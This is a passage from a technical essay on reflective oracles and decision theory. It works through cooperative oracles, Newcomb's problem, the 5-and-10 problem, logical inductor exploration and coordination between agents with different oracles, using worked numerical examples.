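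*Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* calls this by far the most unrealistic assumption and shows why one natural way of dropping it fails. We could replace a player's single response with the set of all responses she might give under different oracles, then apply Kakutani's theorem, but the theorem needs that set to be convex. Suppose player A tosses a fair coin. When asked whether the coin lands heads with probability greater than 1/2, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability q. Player B asks this and plays move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B asks again, then plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. Moves 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities q², q(1 − q) and 1 − q, which trace a curve as q varies, so the set of B's possible responses is not convex.

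With q = 1, B always plays move 1. With q = 1/2, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The midpoint of these two responses is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. To give move 1 a probability of 0.625, q must be about 0.79, but then move 2 has a probability of about 0.166 rather than 0.125. No oracle produces the midpoint, so the set of B's possible responses isn't convex.

Finding a good equilibrium in a particular finite game is a more modest goal. *Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure for this, extended from two players with two moves each to any number of players and moves.

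### What a better oracle can't change

A cooperative oracle has to describe the machines correctly, so it can only choose among consistent solutions. Sometimes several of these are Pareto optimal. If two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the cinema and the other prefers to stay home, Pareto optimality doesn't determine where they go. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only consistent solution for best-replying players, so the oracle must select it.

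Other programs have more solutions. If each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does, every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects 1. But this cooperation is fragile. If the first player still matches the second, but the second cooperates with a probability 0.01 lower than the first player's, or never if that would be negative, the only consistent outcome is that both always defect.

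A small change in the other direction makes cooperation the only solution. Suppose each player cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise copies the other's probability of cooperating. If x and y are the two probabilities, then x = 0.01 + 0.99y and y = 0.01 + 0.99x, which are both true only when x = y = 1. So every reflective oracle leads these players to cooperate with each other. Against someone who always defects, they cooperate only 1 percent of the time. But they also cooperate with someone who always cooperates, whom a player seeking the highest payoff would exploit by defecting.

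Garrabrant also hoped to use cooperative oracles for bargaining. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other accepts or rejects, with nothing for either if she rejects. A responder who insists on $90 gives the proposer a reason to offer it, but two players who both insist on $90 get nothing. A responder who thinks an even split is fair can instead reject an offer of x dollars, for x below 50, with probability

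(50 − x)/(100 − x).

The proposer then keeps 100 − x dollars with probability 50/(100 − x), so his expected payoff is $50 for any demand above $50. If he believes that 60–40 is fair and offers $40, she rejects with probability 1/6. He expects $50 and she expects about $33, so an honest disagreement about fairness loses them some of the $100 in expectation, but not all of it. If she rejected slightly more often, he would expect less than $50 from demanding more than half. Garrabrant notes that this reduces fair division to each player's own standard of fairness, and that how to define such a standard is still wide open.

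### A copy and a predictor

*Reflective oracles and superationality* examined whether agents with an oracle could do better than a Nash equilibrium. The clearest test is the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Let x be the agent's action and y its copy's, where 0 is cooperating and 1 is defecting, and let the agent's payoff be x − 10y. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 10, so each gets 0 if both cooperate and −9 if both defect.

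The players run the same program, which queries the oracle about the comparison machine E at threshold 1/2. The world program makes this query twice, once for each player. When V tests an action, it replaces the agent's own output but leaves the copy's call in place, so defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does. Payoffs range from −10 to 1, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 makes the difference 1/11. E then returns 1 with probability (1/11 + 1)/2 = 6/11. Because this is above the threshold, the oracle must always answer 1, and both players defect.

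Newcomb's problem has the same structure. An open box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only the closed box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take the closed box or both. Let x = 1 mean taking both, and let the predictor make its forecast, y, by putting the agent's own query to the same oracle. The payoff in dollars is

1,000x + 1,000,000(1 − y).

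V again changes x and leaves y to be set by a separate call, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. E therefore returns 1 with probability 501/1001, just above 1/2, and the agent always takes both boxes. Because the predictor always foresees this, the agent gets $1,000.

The oracle has no tie to break here, so its two answers always match, even though they are independent. This predictor is therefore perfect, unlike the version of Death that ran the man's program separately and often went to the wrong city. The agent loses the million because the world program calls the agent twice and V changes the result of only one call. If the world program ran the agent once and used the result as both the choice and the forecast, replacing that result would change both, and the same agent would take one box.

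Judging actions by the evidence they provide doesn't solve the problem for an agent that knows its own program. Suppose the oracle answered 1 with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. The agent could learn nothing about the predictor's answer from its own, because the calls are independent, so it would still expect $1,000 more from taking both boxes. The embedded agents described earlier can cooperate with their copies because they start out unsure what the other player is, so their own actions give them evidence about that player.

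### Choosing a policy

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, instead of choosing an act after learning which situation it is in. This choice is supposed to determine what the agent's program does wherever it runs, including inside a predictor. Jessica Taylor had made a first attempt at a version with reflective oracles by March 2015.

Taylor's agent runs the world twice with altered oracles. In the first run, the oracle always answers 1 to the agent's query about E. In the second, it always answers 0. All other answers stay the same, and E compares the two results. In Newcomb's problem, the first run gives $1,000, because both the choice and the forecast change to 1, and the second gives $1 million. E returns 1 with probability of only about 0.001, so the agent takes one box. When the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against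 its copy, the two runs give −9 and 0, so it cooperates.

The improvement disappears if the predictor asks the oracle about the agent's whole program instead of about E. The program just returns the oracle's answer about E, but a query about the program is a different query, and the altered oracles leave its answer unchanged. The forecast is then the same in both runs, so taking both boxes looks better again. The agent also defects against a copy whose code differs trivially from its own. *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015) calls the method unsatisfactory because the agent acts as if its decision determined only what exact copies do.

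If the altered oracle were reflective, its answers to other queries would be consistent with the change, but such an oracle may not exist. For example, no reflective oracle can answer 0 at threshold 1/2 about a machine that always returns 1. The theorem on choosing answers in advance provides a partial substitute, an oracle that gives the altered answer to the agent's query and is reflective on every other query. This oracle's prediction of the agent's whole program would match the altered choice. But there may be many such oracles, and E can call only the real oracle.

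### Five dollars or ten

Conditional expectations raise another problem, even for an agent acting alone. Suppose an agent wants money and can take either $5 or $10. The wiki page *5-and-10* describes how the agent could reason its way to the wrong choice. It supposes that it takes the $5. Since it knows that it maximizes money, it infers that $5 must be more than $10, and so it takes the $5.

A causal agent avoids this, because V runs the world with each action. An evidential agent needs the expected utility of taking $10 given that it does so:

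E(U | A = 10) = E(U · [A = 10]) / P(A = 10),

where A is the amount taken and [A = 10] is 1 if the agent takes $10 and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain to take $5, this is 0/0, and nothing in probability theory says what value to use. If the agent uses 0, it takes the $5, which makes its certainty correct.

A reflective oracle doesn't prevent this. Let utility be the number of dollars divided by 10, and let C be a machine that runs the world repeatedly until it has found one run in which the agent takes $10 and one in which the agent takes $5. C then returns 1 with probability (u₁₀ − u₅ + 1)/2, where u₁₀ and u₅ are the utilities in those runs. The agent takes $10 if the oracle answers 1 to the query (C, 1/2), and $5 otherwise.

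Let q be the probability that the agent takes $10. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, C finds both kinds of run and returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The oracle must then always answer 1, which contradicts the assumption that q is strictly between 0 and 1. If q = 1, C searches forever for a run in which the agent takes $5. A machine that never halts can have any cutoff, so the oracle may always answer 1. If q = 0, C searches forever for a run in which the agent takes $10, and the oracle may always answer 0. So the agent always takes $10 under some reflective oracles and always takes $5 under others.

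Forced exploration removes the bad solution. If the agent takes each amount at random 1 percent of the time whatever the oracle answers, C always halts and returns 1 with probability 0.75. The oracle must then answer 1, and the agent takes $10 in 99 percent of cases. It gets $9.95 on average, so exploring costs it 5 cents per decision. If the rarely chosen action lost $10,000 instead, exploring at the same rate would cost about $100 per decision.

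A predictor that gives every possible history a nonzero probability also avoids dividing by zero. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies an evidential agent that uses such a predictor, the reflective version of Solomonoff induction, to predict its own actions along with its percepts. The agent may still give an action a tiny probability, for instance after reading its own source code, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then. In Wyeth's example, a strong swimmer may never jump into the water because it can't be sure it will then choose to swim, much like the Self-AIXI agent that never opens its door.

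Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own decision rule. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can undervalue actions that it doesn't take. He thinks cooperative oracles might repair the proof but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Another of his results, on environments that sometimes change the agent's action, assumes that every action has a fixed chance of being substituted. He admits in a footnote that this assumption makes the agent explore without choosing to.

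Leike and colleagues used Thompson sampling to reach equilibrium in unknown games. Like forced exploration, it can do permanent harm in a single trial.

### Learning from a market

An agent that uses a logical inductor can learn the same mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that takes $5 on day n if the inductor's market assigns a higher expected utility to taking $5 than to taking $10, and takes $10 otherwise. With at least one logical inductor, this agent eventually takes $5 every time.

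To build one, we give most of the market's initial wealth to a single trader who deals in conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition isn't met. The trader bets that utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes $5, which is correct, and 0 if it takes $10, which is false. The trader has enough money for these bets to set the prices, so the agent takes $5. The false bets are then void, so the trader loses no money on them and can do the same the next day.

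In a comment, Eisenstat pointed out that this example has an easy solution, since the agent can prove what each choice pays. With a market that gave proved statements probability 1 and respected simple logical relations between sentences, the agent would choose correctly. The difficulty remains when an agent can't prove what its actions lead to and must generalize from experience. Another commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep every action's probability above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that a high probability isn't enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10.

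Garrabrant's agent explores without a coin. It takes $5 if the market's probability that it will do so is below ε, applies the same rule to $10 next, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected value. Once the agent has learned to prefer $10, "the agent takes $5 today" is true exactly when its price is below ε, which makes it the liar sentence with p = ε. The price therefore stays close to ε, and the days on which the agent explores look random to every efficient trader. Garrabrant shows that the share of days on which it takes $5 keeps returning to ε or less.

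A comment on *What would I do? Self-prediction in simple algorithms* explains why a logical inductor has to learn from real failures. People can often predict the results of actions they have never taken, because they assume the world follows simple rules. An agent that assumes only that its world is computable can't rule out a world that rewards an action it always avoids.

### When exploring teaches the wrong lesson

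Exploration also changes what an action reveals. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus $100 times the probability the market assigns that day to its taking $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor has no more information than the agent. Let ε be 0.01.

| Usual choice | Average bonus for the forecast | Payoff from the usual choice | Payoff when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
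| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $11 | $6 |

The market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the bonus is about the same on those days as on any other. An agent that usually takes $5 learns from exploring that taking $10 earns $5 more, so it switches. As the market comes to predict the switch, the bonus shrinks from $99 to $1, but nothing in the agent's experience connects this loss to its choice. On most days it ends up with $11 instead of the $104 it could have had.

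The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the agent's occasional defections surprise the opponent and earn the agent high rewards, so it learns to defect and the opponent learns to expect defection.

A predictor that can foresee exploration would correct this lesson, but Garrabrant gives a second example in which that isn't enough. A fair coin determines a bit b, which the agent sees and the predictor doesn't. If b = 1, the agent gets the amount it takes, plus $100 if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken $5 if b had been 0.

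| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that decides after seeing b always takes $10. When b is 0, the forecast can't benefit the agent, and when b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player with a weak hand may accept a loss so that her behavior doesn't reveal when she has a strong one. Before the coin toss, the agent would want to commit to the third policy, or to replace its decision rule with one that follows that policy.

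A Bayesian agent can solve this by returning to its prior and choosing the best policy from there. Garrabrant writes that nobody knows how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs aren't an earlier set of beliefs updated on evidence. It has no prior to return to that already includes enough mathematical knowledge to compare the policies. The introspection and self-trust theorems constrain the market's expectations of its later prices, but they don't provide a way to choose a policy.

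### Players with different oracles

The agents in these examples all consult the same oracle, and the definition guarantees correct answers only about machines that call that oracle. If the first player uses O₁ and the second uses O₂, O₁'s answer about the second player's program describes what that program would do if it called O₁ instead of O₂.

In Matching Pennies, it makes no difference if the players use different oracles, because every reflective oracle gives their queries a probability of 1/2. But in the game with payoffs of 1 and 0.5, O₁ may lead its user to choose 1 while O₂ leads its user to choose 0. Each player chooses the best reply to her oracle's forecast, but the forecast is wrong because the other player uses a different oracle, so both get nothing.

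If the game repeats, the players can learn. Wyeth and colleagues offer a partial defense, because every strategy that an ordinary program can compute to any precision is available with every reflective oracle. A player therefore has a grain of truth about any opponent who follows such a strategy, whether or not the opponent has an oracle. This may not hold for an opponent who plans with her own oracle. For example, O₂ might solve the halting problem, and its user might show heads in round n exactly when the nth program halts. If O₁ can't be used to solve the halting problem, no machine using O₁ can play this strategy, so the first player's prior may give it probability 0, in which case the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

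Players could use limit-computability to agree on an oracle, since those who run the same search program with the same numbering of queries approximate the same oracle. They still have to agree on the program, and because nobody can tell when a guess is final, players who stop the search at different times may have different answers. Wyeth and colleagues say their result makes Nash equilibria natural only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle."

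Realistic agents would need bounded substitutes for the oracle, and these would probably not be unique either. One remedy would be a natural class of oracles that all let an agent do at least approximately the same things. The class couldn't include every reflective oracle, since some solve the halting problem and others don't. Agents with different oracles from this class could at least represent each other's strategies, but they could still choose different options at the start of the coordination game.
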